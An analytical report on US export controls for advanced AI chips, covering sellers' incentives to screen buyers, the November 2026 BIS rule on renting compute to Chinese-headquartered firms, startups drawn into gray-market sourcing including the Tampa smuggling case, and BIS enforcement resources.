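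Huang concedes in his written statement that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He is right, because only a government can compare a company's sales records with customs declarations and bank transfers. But Nvidia can do a lot by itself with the information server makers already have.

### Whether stricter checks pay

The checks themselves are cheap. If a background investigation and a site visit cost $50,000, they would add less than 0.2% to an order of 100 servers at $281,000 each. Most of the cost of checking customers comes from sales the company delays or refuses.

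Suppose that a seller suspects diversion and cares only about money. It gains its profit margin if it makes the sale, and risks a civil penalty, which can reach 200% of the transaction's value but in Seagate's case came to about 27%. Dividing the margin by the penalty gives the chance of punishment above which refusing is the better choice:

| Profit margin on the sale | Penalty of 200% | Penalty of 27% |
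|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 37% |
| 70% | 35% | Never worth refusing |

A high-margin seller facing the lower penalty would still profit even if BIS caught it every time. This is a problem for enforcement because chipmakers tend to have much higher margins than server makers. Chipmakers are also less likely to be penalized when someone further down the supply chain diverts the hardware. Fines should therefore worry server makers more than chipmakers.

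When chips are scarce, refusing a sale costs less than the table suggests, because a seller with a waiting list can offer the same servers to the next customer and lose a few weeks at most. Refusing becomes expensive when supply catches up with demand, and compliance teams are likely to come under the most pressure then.

Investors can punish a company much more heavily than BIS usually does. Super Micro's shares lost more than $6 billion the day after the charges, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026), although the company was not a defendant. BIS's $300 million penalty against Seagate was about a twentieth of that. Shareholders often sue after such a fall, and to win a securities fraud case they generally have to show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement. Executives therefore have good reason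 to look thoroughly for diversion before announcing that there is no evidence of it.

Nvidia also needs officials in Washington to trust it, because it needs their permission to sell H200s to China and, since November 2026, to ship advanced chips to many customers in Southeast Asia. If officials doubt Nvidia's customer checks, they can ask for more evidence with each application, which would delay honest buyers too.

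These losses fall mainly on the company and its shareholders, often years after a salesperson has collected a commission. A seller could instead pay the commission on a large order only after an inspector has found the servers running in the buyer's data centre.

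## When renting out computing power needs a licence

An inspector can confirm that every server is still in a data centre without learning who uses them. This mattered less in law until 19 November 2026, because a Chinese company could generally rent chips abroad that it wasn't allowed to buy. Since then, a company supplying advanced chips to a data centre has needed a US licence if it knows the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, elsewhere in Country Group D:5, or in Macau.

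### Why renting was outside the controls

BIS's advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 left rental outside the EAR, which fits the agency's usual understanding of an export. A company exports a server when it ships one abroad, and it exports software when it sends a copy abroad or lets someone there download it. Renting out a server does neither, because the customer only exchanges data with a machine that stays where it is.

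BIS took a similar view of software on American servers, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. People abroad could use the software remotely as long as they couldn't download it and didn't receive code, a licence key or controlled technology.

A company gains fairly little from owning the chips it uses to train an AI model. If it rents 2,000 H100s for three years, it can do the same calculations as a company that buys them, and it can copy the finished weights home as a file. It can't resell the chips, and the data centre's operator can cut it off, but neither matters much to a developer whose aim is to train a model.

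A January 2026 BIS rule on selling certain chips to China (Federal Register, 2026) had already required Chinese recipients of licensed chips to screen remote users and keep out unauthorised ones. The requirement covers only chips BIS has approved for sale to China, so it does not apply to a Chinese company renting from a data centre in Malaysia.

### Chinese companies that rented abroad

Press reports have described INF Tech, a Chinese AI startup, using Nvidia chips in Indonesia and Tencent using them in Japan, and treated both arrangements as lawful at the time. According to Bloomberg reporting summarised in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026), TikTok's owner, ByteDance, is a customer of Malaysian facilities run by Bridge Data Centres, which is backed by the American investment firm Bain Capital. The same reporting covers two smaller companies: Digital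 Halo, whose data centre in Malaysia serves Alibaba, and Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that gets business from ByteDance.

Loans to data centre companies in the Asia-Pacific region grew from almost nothing in 2023 to more than $49 billion. Many of those data centres have tenants other than Chinese companies, so the figure indicates how quickly the industry grew, not how much of it Chinese companies used.

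A better measure is an October 2026 estimate by the Institute for Progress, cited in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026). It estimated that remote access would provide roughly a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies would then be renting about half as much computing power abroad as they had at home. Epoch AI's median estimate is that diverted chips made up about a third of the computing power inside China at the end of 2025. Rental could therefore be about as important as smuggling, although the two shares refer to different years and different totals.

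Chinese companies' reactions also suggest that rental mattered. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that the new rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the next versions of Tencent's models. Alibaba warned the next day that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad.

### What the new rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it binds companies immediately while the agency collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. The rule uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because of Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. The term applies regardless of how capable a system is, so an H100 from 2022 now counts as an SI chip.

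A new section of the EAR, § 744.24, covers rental. It requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer covered chips and servers when the company doing so knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power, directly or indirectly, to the restricted group of customers. The EAR's broad definition of knowledge applies here too. The section does not classify renting out a chip as an export.

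The restriction depends on where the customer is headquartered, not where the data centre is. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the restriction as covering data centres in countries under a US arms embargo, but it also covers one in Frankfurt that serves a company headquartered in Beijing. The restriction does seem to leave a gap for data centres in the United States. An operator in Texas that buys its chips from an American seller isn't exporting, reexporting or transferring them within a foreign country, so the section doesn't obviously stop it from renting them to a Chinese company.

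The licence requirement can also arise long after the sale. Suppose a Spanish operator buys 1,000 H100s to serve local banks, loses the banks as customers two years later, and wants to rent the chips to ByteDance. The change of use counts as a transfer even though the chips don't move, so the operator needs a licence first. Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement applies to whoever has the chips, including a second owner who took no part in the original export.

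A company also can't avoid the licence requirement by building the chips into a foreign product. The EAR normally exempt some foreign-made goods whose American content is below a set share of their value, known as the *de minimis* level, but this exemption doesn't apply to US-origin chips when the company knows about a prohibited use.

BIS will review applications case by case. This is more lenient than its usual presumption of denial when Chinese-headquartered companies seek to buy the most powerful chips, so BIS could let a company rent chips it wouldn't be allowed to buy. But BIS doesn't presume approval either, so an operator can't safely promise a tenant that the chips will be available.

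According to Faisal, the rule presumes that an exporter knows of a prohibited use if a foreign data centre can't or won't disclose its ownership. An exporter that asks its customers very few questions therefore gains much less from not asking than a domestic seller does under the ordinary knowledge standard. The presumption concerns who owns the data centre, though, and the exporter still has to find out who the tenants are.

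### How many chips the threshold allows

"Significant" computing power means more than 12,000,000 TPP. Dividing that by the TPP of one chip gives the number an operator can provide to these customers without a licence:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips within the limit | Most full eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 | 300 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 94 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 41 |

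The conversion can be checked against Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, which equated 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or about 15,800 TPP each.

This is a low threshold for a commercial data centre. At the $281,000 per server in the Lui indictment, 95 H100 servers would cost about $27 million, and their chips would draw up to about 530 kilowatts. The threshold is also less than half of the abandoned Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance of 26.9 million TPP per buyer, although that allowance counted chips shipped to a buyer, whether or not the buyer had Chinese customers.

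A tenant that stays under the threshold could still train a model like DeepSeek's V3, but more slowly. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used for V3, which calculate as fast as H100s, total about 32 million TPP. A tenant just under the threshold would need about 2.7 times as long to do the same amount of calculation, assuming its chips worked equally efficiently.

TPP measures how fast chips can calculate, so the threshold doesn't depend on how long a customer rents them. A Chinese company that wants 3,000 H100s for one week is over the limit, while one that rents 700 for a year is under it and gets about twelve times as much computing done. This suits a rule meant to prevent companies from training very large models, because developers want many chips at once for that. It does less to limit running experiments or answering users' questions, because a company can spread that work over many months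 or places.

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as networked sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two linked halls with 500 H100s each would count as 1,000, so splitting a cluster between buildings doesn't by itself keep an operator under the limit. It is less clear how the threshold applies when a Chinese customer rents 700 chips from each of ten unrelated operators and connects them with its own software, because the operators may not know about one another.

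It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each tenant separately or to all tenants combined. The rule's introduction refers to computing power provided to "an entity" in one place and to "companies" in others. If four unrelated Chinese tenants rent 200 H100s each, none comes close to the limit alone, but together they exceed it. The word "aggregate" in the threshold suggests adding them up, and a cautious operator would do so until BIS clarifies the point. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the aggregation method as key subjects for comments.

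### Existing tenants and recommender systems

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to the restricted customers have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. A pending application apparently isn't enough, because they must have the licence by then. The comment period ends only four weeks before the deadline, so BIS would have to act unusually fast to change the threshold before operators have to comply.

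An operator that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions". BIS could cut off newer chips, which most operators want, and the spare parts they depend on. The threat may matter little to a company that never intends to buy another American chip. A separate clause gives qualifying shipments already on their way 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products, videos or advertisements to show each user. BIS reasons that these don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could be very valuable to ByteDance, whose TikTok depends on recommendations, and to Alibaba, which runs online shops.

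The exception will be difficult to police because a recommender and a language model can run on the same chips. A tenant could rent 5,000 H100s for recommendations and use them to train a language model at night. An operator that rents out whole servers usually can't see what its tenants calculate, but it can see how much power the servers draw and how much data passes between them. Chips that answer requests from shoppers should be busiest when people are shopping, while training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks. But companies also train their recommenders, and to the operator this could look much like training a language model.

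### The five countries and the American exemption

Under the second requirement, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if the data centre has no Chinese tenants. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The rule also restores the licence requirements that the Diffusion Rule had replaced for countries on the older lists of concern.

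Shipments to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter meets reporting obligations. The reports are monthly, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The exemption doesn't extend to § 744.24, so an American operator also needs a licence to provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. For a new data centre in Malaysia, the two requirements combine like this:

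| Headquarters of the data centre's owner | Chinese customers at or below 12 million TPP | Chinese customers above 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No licence, but the exporter must report | Licence |
| Malaysia, Japan or France | Licence | Licence |

An American cloud company therefore can't use the exemption to take over ByteDance's business, but it does have an advantage in competing for other customers. Suppose an American company and a Malaysian one both want to rent 4,000 H100s in Malaysian data centres to a Japanese carmaker. The American company can order the chips immediately, while the Malaysian company has to wait for a licence. A six-month wait would cost it about $35 million in revenue, assuming a price of $2 per chip per hour, and the carmaker may not be willing to wait. Local operators may therefore lose their Chinese tenants and be at a disadvantage when they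 try to replace them.

One can reasonably argue for treating the two companies differently, because US authorities can more easily demand records from an American parent company and prosecute its executives. BIS also learns from the reports where the chips are supposed to be. The threat of punishment is probably quite effective against a large American cloud company with valuable business at home.

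An exemption based on American headquarters is weak because where a buyer is based is poor evidence of its honesty. Hao Global and EarthMade were both American companies. A smuggler who needed a licence to sell to a Malaysian front company might now set up an American parent for it, while a well-established Japanese telecoms company building in Malaysia still has to apply for a licence. Monthly reports would help only if officials checked them against the hardware. An exemption based on a company's record of inspections and compliance would reflect the risk better, although BIS would need staff to assess each applicant.

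A foreign operator could instead build in a country that isn't on the list. If the operator isn't Chinese-owned and the country has no earlier licence requirement, only § 744.24 would affect its supply. But this is risky for a building meant to last decades, because the Secretary can add countries to the list.

### Legal objections

The law firm Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions in the rule about the legal status of earlier data centre projects with Chinese remote users "significant but contestable". Companies had signed contracts and borrowed money relying on BIS's two opinions.

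In the rule, BIS describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls", since Chinese-headquartered companies already needed a licence to buy these chips anywhere. This is a good argument for restricting rental from now on, but it doesn't show that rental was already restricted. If anything, the word "extension" suggests that it wasn't. As of early December 2026, BIS appears not to have publicly answered Morrison Foerster's criticism.

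The dispute affects current business as well as penalties for past conduct. If an earlier deployment involved an unlawful export, General Prohibition Ten could bar people who know about it from servicing, financing or buying the servers today, even if the operator drops all its Chinese tenants before February.

It is unclear whether BIS has the power to regulate remote access at all. Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act want Congress to grant that power explicitly, so an opponent of the rule could argue that BIS lacks it now. The way BIS wrote § 744.24 partly avoids this argument, because the agency clearly can attach conditions to the shipment of a chip. Its position looks weaker for chips that an operator installed years ago, with no new shipment or change of use since. That may be why the stated consequence for existing services is the loss of future exports, which BIS can certainly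 restrict.

Other objections concern how the government made the rule. BIS gave no notice and took no comments before issuing it. Johnson reports that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to do this. BIS also stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan. That is odd, but BIS issued the rule in its own name, so it isn't obvious that the authorship makes the rule legally defective. The authorship may matter more in practice, because BIS's own officials now have to interpret a text that others wrote.

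Beijing has called the restrictions on remote access "economic coercion", and its Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

### What an operator has to ask its tenants

Lenders have reacted faster than the courts could. The News International reported on 4 December that banks increasingly want borrowers to prove they hold US licences before drawing money to buy chips (*US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres*, 2026). Dina (2026) reported in *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* that Citigroup and JPMorgan had already added export-control terms to a loan for Bridge, which used to supply Megaspeed. Faisal adds that the clause makes Bridge responsible for complying with the controls and could let the lenders declare a default if it doesn't.

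Four loans worth a total of $7.8 billion face delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. By far the largest is the $6.6 billion loan that Bridge is seeking. Several banks are reassessing a $480 million loan to Aolani, and one bank has declined to join a $372 million loan to Digital Halo. Nobody had reported a cancelled deal by late November, but bankers in Singapore warned that loans for AI chips in Southeast Asia could be delayed by six to twelve months. Analysts at S&P Global Ratings expected lenders to stay cautious even if Washington reversed the rule.

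The law firm Katten told clients that the main risk lies in who a data centre's customers are and not in where it stands. BIS requires "robust due diligence" on them, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from the restricted countries. In practice an operator needs answers to five questions before it signs a tenant:

- Where is the tenant's headquarters, and where is its ultimate parent's?
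- Will the tenant use all the computing power itself, or resell some of it?
- How many chips of each model will it use, here and at any linked sites?
- What will it use them for, and does it rely on the recommender exception?
- Will it give notice before its owners, customers or uses change?

A certificate of incorporation doesn't show who owns a company or where it is run from. A company registered in Singapore may have a Chinese parent, or its executives may run it from Shanghai. The operator can ask for an ownership chart up to the ultimate parent, the directors' names, and the address where senior managers work. It can then compare these with company registers and the source of the rental payments.

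Resale is harder to check because the operator may never deal with the final customers. Suppose an operator in Johor, Malaysia, rents 600 H100s to Chinese companies and 400 to a reseller in Singapore, and counts all its Chinese customers together. The direct rentals account for 9.5 million TPP, which leaves room for 157 more H100s under the threshold. If the reseller rents 158 or more of its 400 to Chinese companies, the operator has crossed the threshold. The operator could write a limit of 157 into the reseller's contract, along with a right to see the customer list and to suspend service. It would also need to check the list regularly, because the reseller could stay at 157 for months and then sign one more Chinese customer.

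## How startups are drawn into gray-market sourcing

Young AI companies are drawn into the gray market, where chips are resold outside the maker's authorised channels, for three reasons. Some need chips, but suppliers serve larger customers first. Some cloud startups have borrowed to buy chips and can't find enough customers to rent them. For a Chinese developer, restricted chips may be the best it can get. There is little evidence on how often this leads to a violation. The defendants in the American cases are mostly traders, distributors and IT firms, and there seems to be no public count of startups that buy from brokers.

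### Buying from a broker

A server maker with limited stock has good reason to serve a customer who wants 1,000 servers before one who wants ten. The smaller customer may have to wait months for machines that a broker offers to deliver next week. Brokers match buyers with hardware that somebody else owns, such as surplus stock or the assets of a failed company. This business is lawful, and an American startup can buy H100 servers from an American broker and run them in Ohio without a licence.

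Buying the servers is a violation if the startup knows that somebody exported them illegally. Suppose the ten servers are in a Malaysian warehouse, and the export papers name a data centre that never installed them. The startup needs to ask whether the shipment required a licence and whether that licence allows a new user. If the broker won't answer and the startup buys anyway, General Prohibition Ten could apply to the startup, even though it has never exported anything.

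Sometimes the broker mainly wants to use the startup's name. A company that already buys from Dell or Super Micro will pass their checks more easily than a new shell company, so a broker might offer it a commission to order 20 extra servers and hand them over. If the servers are going to China, the startup has misled the seller about the end user, and its founders could face the same charges as the broker.

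In a case against a Chinese national and two Americans, the U.S. Department of Justice described two failed orders placed by an intermediary. The first, in October 2023, included 600 servers with chips from a Californian company, supposedly for a customer in Thailand. The sale fell through after the chipmaker couldn't verify the end user. In April 2024 the intermediary ordered another 500 servers for a second Thai company and signed a certificate naming it as the end user, but that order also failed. Hao Global did get its chips, and The Wire China reported that Lenovo supplied them. Lenovo called the deal a standard domestic sale to a buyer that had falsified its identity.

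Even a lawful purchase from a broker can be a bad bargain if it comes without a warranty. A 5% discount on ten servers at $281,000 each saves about $140,000. The servers contain 80 chips worth roughly $31,000 each, so replacing five failed chips would cost the startup more than it saved. If the chips turn out to be restricted and diverted, Nvidia provides no support or repairs, its spokesperson John Rizzo told The Verge.

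### Whether scarcity drives the trade

A startup that can rent chips shouldn't pay a broker much extra to avoid a wait, even though shortage is the obvious reason to use one. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, an eight-chip server rents for about $11,700 a month. Renting through a three-month wait would cost about $35,000 per server, so paying a broker a premium much above 12% makes little sense.

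The 30–50% markup reported in China in 2025 equals the cost of renting a chip for seven to twelve months, or about four to six months if the rental price were twice as high. Few startups with a free choice would pay that. The legal restriction explains the markup better than a worldwide shortage does, because a shortage would raise prices in Houston as well as in Shenzhen.

Ordinary shortages probably explain why honest startups talk to brokers. This is hard to test because public figures on waiting times for small orders are scarce. The best current evidence is the undelivered server orders and the loan delays of up to twelve months reported in Southeast Asia, where much of the delay now has legal causes.

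At $2 an hour, avoiding a twelve-month wait is worth about as much as the highest Chinese markup. An honest Malaysian startup could therefore be tempted to pay a local broker almost as much as a smuggler's customer pays. The new licence requirement may make diversion harder but also push some lawful buyers towards the gray market.

### The Tampa case

The prosecution with the closest known link to a cloud startup is in Tampa, Florida. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens And Chinese Nationals Arrested For Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), four people conspired from September 2023 to November 2025 to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The buyer was Janford Realtor, a company owned and controlled by Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li. Prosecutors say it never took part in a real-estate transaction. FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for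 fencing advanced computer parts to China* reported that the company had a phony office address and that there was an attempt to rename it "Janford AI Solutions Realty", which would have fit its purchases slightly better.

Ho, Li and Jing Chen allegedly found customers in China and placed orders through Janford and another American company. Ho and others then bought the chips from several vendors, including an Alabama electronics company run by Brian Raymond, according to the indictment as reported in *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025).

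The indictment covers four exports. The first two took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Agents stopped the other two, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and 50 separate H200s. The government is seeking forfeiture of the H200s. The 400 A100s have about as much computing power as 126 H100s, or 16 full servers, so the completed exports were far smaller than those in the Super Micro case.

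Prosecutors say more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China funded the scheme. *Tech company CTO and others indicted for exporting Nvidia chips to China* (Brodkin, 2025) lists nine transfers of between $237,248 and $1,150,000 and describes commissions among the accused. At the prices in other cases, the completed exports of A100s would be worth about $3.1 million, and all four shipments about $8 million. The known transfers would cover the completed exports but only about half of the total. Perhaps the buyers had paid only deposits on the later shipments, or some payments have not been made public.

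Raymond's company could normally sell to a Florida buyer without a licence, so the case against him depends on what he knew. Prosecutors allege that all four defendants knew the exports needed licences and lied about the destination. They charged Raymond with two counts of export violations, one of smuggling, seven of money laundering and two of conspiracy. Ho faced the same conspiracy counts, plus four of export violations, three of smuggling and nine of money laundering. Li and Chen faced fewer charges.

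Prosecutors didn't name Raymond's company in the indictment. Gerut used Raymond's LinkedIn profile to identify it as Bitworks, which advertised itself as a certified Nvidia cloud partner. The profile also listed Raymond as chief technology officer of Corvex, a cloud startup in Virginia, starting in October 2025.

Corvex (2025) announced on 10 November that it would go public by merging with Movano, a medical-device company. It listed Raymond among its leaders and said he would help run the combined company. Agents arrested him nine days later. Corvex told Gerut that he had been a consultant who was becoming an employee, that it had withdrawn the job offer, and that it had no part in the alleged conduct. Prosecutors haven't accused Corvex of anything. A consultant can hold an executive title, but investors reading the announcement would reasonably have assumed he was already an established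 part of its management.

The arrest could have been costly, because Corvex had just raised $37.1 million alongside the merger agreement, and Movano another $3 million. The companies still completed the merger in March 2026, roughly on schedule, and Corvex (2026) did not list Raymond among the leaders. So an executive's arrest need not prevent an acquisition, at least when prosecutors don't connect the startup's own hardware to the case.

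Axelbank (2026) reported on 8 December 2026, in *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips*, that a Tampa man who used the fake real-estate office had pleaded guilty to federal export violations. He could be either Ho or Chen, who both lived in Tampa when agents arrested them, and a plea by either man doesn't establish Raymond's guilt. A week earlier, EconoTimes had reported guilty pleas and judgments across five prosecutions, including this one, but it attributed a plea to only one defendant, Willy Sun in the Super Micro case.

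Prison sentences can be far shorter than the 20-year maximum for each export count. In June 2026, a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

### Chips a cloud startup can't fill

A cloud startup that buys servers on credit has to make the same loan payments whether or not anyone rents them, and the servers lose value in the meantime. A founder close to default is more likely to consider offers they would otherwise refuse.

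A startup with idle servers may get an offer to buy them. Smugglers can outbid honest buyers because the servers sell for more in China, so a surprisingly high offer is a warning sign. If a broker offers $300,000 for a year-old server that cost $281,000, the startup should ask who the final buyer is and why they would pay so much. Selling the server to another American company is lawful unless the startup knows that the buyer will divert it, but shipping it abroad can require a licence regardless of what the startup knows. The startup's loan agreement may also forbid the sale, since the servers are usually the lender's collateral.

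The other offer is a large tenant, which is often ordinary business. In January 2026, for example, Corvex announced that a battery-technology company would lease a dedicated cluster of H200s on a long-term contract. Such a deal becomes a problem when the tenant wants a lot of chips quickly and won't say who its owners are.

Consider a Finnish cloud company with 200 servers in Helsinki, which contain 1,600 H100s. The servers cost $56.2 million. The company paid $14.2 million itself and borrowed the other $42 million over three years at 12% interest, so its loan payments are about $16.7 million a year. Power, space and staff cost another $5 million a year. At $2 per chip per hour, it has to rent out 78% of its chips, or about 1,250, to cover these costs, but its customers use only 600.

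A company registered in Singapore offers to rent the other 1,000 for two years and to pay the first six months, $8.8 million, in advance. Its shareholder is an investment fund that won't name its investors. If the tenant's parent is in China, 1,000 H100s would exceed the limit of 12 million TPP, and the Finnish company would need a US licence. But 700 would not, provided that none of its other customers are from the restricted countries:

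| | No new tenant | Tenant rents 700 | Tenant rents 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips rented in total | 600 | 1,300 | 1,600 |
| Yearly revenue | $10.5 million | $22.8 million | $28.0 million |
| Yearly costs, including the loan | $21.7 million | $21.7 million | $21.7 million |
| Result | −$11.2 million | +$1.0 million | +$6.3 million |

If the company accepts all 1,000 and learns after four months that the tenant is Chinese-owned, it has to suspend the service until it gets a licence. If the contract requires it to refund the two unused months, it owes $2.9 million, and if it takes six months to find another tenant, it loses another $5.6 million, for a total of $8.5 million, compared with about $2.1 million earned while the tenant was there. The bank might also declare a default, which would put the founders' $14.2 million at risk before BIS imposed any penalty.

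Renting out only 700 chips gives up $5.3 million a year but keeps the company solvent even if the tenant turns out to be Chinese. The company would still need to screen the tenant against US lists and rule out military uses, because other controls apply below the limit.

### When the developer is Chinese

A Chinese startup that uses only Chinese chips, which are slower, is under pressure to match rivals that may have better hardware. Offers of restricted chips typically come from a distributor inside China, or from a local company that has bought servers and rents them out, as Moonshot's disputed financing filings describe.

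By the time a developer buys or uses diverted servers, someone has usually already violated US law by exporting them without a licence. If the developer knows this, it violates US law too, because General Prohibition Ten also applies abroad. Chinese law reportedly allows the purchase, so the founders may feel they are doing nothing wrong and face no trouble at home.

BIS can put a startup that buys diverted chips on the Entity List, which would make it hard for the startup to obtain any American hardware and may deter foreign investors and acquirers. If US prosecutors bring charges, a founder risks arrest when travelling to the United States or to a country that would extradite them. But these risks matter little to a founder who expects to raise money, buy hardware and sell only in China.

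Rizzo has called data centres assembled from smuggled products a "nonstarter, both technically and economically". That may be close to true of the largest sites, but it is too strong for a startup that needs a few dozen servers. Such a startup can also still lawfully rent several hundred H100s from a foreign data centre and avoid the markup, if the operator's other Chinese customers leave room under the threshold. Diverted chips are more tempting to a developer who wants thousands in one place.

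### What compliance costs by size

Little public data exists on what AI startups spend on export compliance, but much of the cost doesn't depend on the size of the deal. If investigating a buyer and visiting its data centre costs $50,000, a company selling five servers spends 3.6% of the order's value on the check, while one selling 1,000 servers spends less than 0.02%. A reseller with thin margins could lose much of its profit on the smaller order and will be tempted to skip the visit.

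Yearly costs work in a similar way. Suppose the Finnish company spends $300,000 a year on one compliance manager and outside lawyers. That would be about 1% of its revenue with every chip rented and almost 3% with only 600 rented, so compliance takes the largest share of revenue when the company most needs tenants. A cloud company with revenue of $10 billion could spend $15 million on a compliance department, and that would be only 0.15% of its revenue. These figures are assumed, but the difference would remain even if they were off by several times.

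Small companies do have the advantage that one person can see more of each deal. The founder of a company with ten tenants can know all of them, and whoever negotiates the contract may also see the payments arrive. At Cadence, different employees each saw only some of the warning signs. A startup can avoid that problem by having one person review each large deal from start to finish, as long as that person's bonus doesn't depend on the deal.

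### Safeguards a startup can afford

Before buying from a broker, a startup can ask for the original invoice, the serial numbers and any export licence, then ask the server maker who first bought the machines. These checks make it much harder to sell the startup stolen or diverted hardware, but the papers may be forged and the maker may refuse to discuss another customer. Serial-number stickers are also weak evidence because they can be swapped, as allegedly happened in the Super Micro case. Software can read a chip's serial number while the server is running, so the startup should ask for this test before it pays.

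Tracing who owns a buyer or tenant isn't enough. Janford was a Florida company, and its co-owner Ho was a US citizen living in Tampa. After the arrests, the local US attorney, Greg Kehoe, asked a better question: what was a realty company doing sending chips to Malaysia and Thailand? A seller could have asked where Janford planned to run ten supercomputers.

Contracts can limit the damage when a check fails. The Finnish company could cap the tenant at 700 chips, forbid it to resell computing power without permission, and reserve the right to suspend service if the tenant's ownership changes. The company could also hold the prepaid rent in a separate account, so that having to refund it doesn't bankrupt the company. None of this stops a tenant from lying, and a lawsuit against a shell company may recover nothing.

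Refusing to hand over hardware is probably a cloud startup's strongest protection, because a tenant can't smuggle servers that stay in the startup's racks. If the startup has to sell some, it can offer them to the manufacturer or to a buyer whose data centre confirms the order. This protection may end if the startup defaults, because its lender or a liquidator may then sell the servers to the highest bidder.

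A startup should also ask a senior recruit about any hardware business they still own, including who its largest customers are and where the chips went. A background check probably won't reveal a secret investigation, and a recruit can lie. But the questions take only an hour, and a company about to merge has good reason to ask them before announcing the deal.

If a startup discovers that it has diverted servers, it should stop using them, leave them where they are and call an export lawyer. Repairing them or quietly selling them could be another violation. Inventing an explanation is worse. In the Houston case, the U.S. Department of Justice accuses Benlin Yuan of directing discussions about a story his company could use to get detained hardware back.

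## Whether the United States can enforce its own rules

The United States has broken up several large smuggling operations, but BIS has few officials for the size of the trade, and even its largest fines can't hurt a front company with no money. Former officials also allege that the Commerce Department's leaders impeded dozens of chip investigations in 2025. The department denies this.

### Who does what

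BIS's licensing officers decide whether a company may send particular chips to a particular buyer. Its special agents investigate companies that shipped without a licence or lied to get one, and they can detain goods before export, as they did in New Jersey. BIS can impose civil penalties itself, but it needs a Justice Department prosecutor to bring criminal charges.

The FBI can also investigate export violations, and it has far more agents than BIS. Customs officers inspect cargo at American ports and airports. Abroad, BIS relies on export control officers, who carry out end-use checks. In these checks, they visit sites to confirm that exported goods are at the location and with the recipient listed in the paperwork.

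Suppose an export control officer visits a data centre in Thailand and can't find 50 servers that a Californian company shipped there. BIS agents can collect the serial numbers from the seller, customs officials can supply the export declaration, and a prosecutor can get bank records through a grand jury. If the case goes to trial, a licensing officer may have to testify that the shipment needed a licence.

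That testimony could matter a lot, because the government has been prosecuting chip smugglers while negotiating over chip sales to China. Aaron Zelinsky, a former national security prosecutor, said in Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* that Washington was "sending mixed messages about the importance of these export controls". A defendant could try to use those messages to argue that he didn't know his conduct was illegal, and prosecutors in a criminal case have to prove that he did.

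### Budgets, staff and end-use checks

In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Jeffrey Kessler (2026), the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that his enforcement officials had "more cases and leads than they can handle". He asked Congress to more than double their number in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. The table combines his figures with agency-wide totals from *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* by the trade lawyer Olga Torres (2026).

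| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| BIS's total budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit's budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

These officials police all goods under the EAR, including aircraft parts and machine tools as well as chips. In June 2025, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers had probably made $140 million in profit from three reported chip cases, which is more than the enforcement unit's budget for 2026.

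Kessler also presented rising penalties as evidence that enforcement had improved. BIS imposed $16 million in penalties in 2024 and $324 million in 2025, a twentyfold increase. But the increase would be far smaller if measured from 2023, when the Seagate penalty alone was $300 million. A few large settlements determine these totals, so the totals are weak evidence of how likely BIS is to catch an ordinary smuggler.

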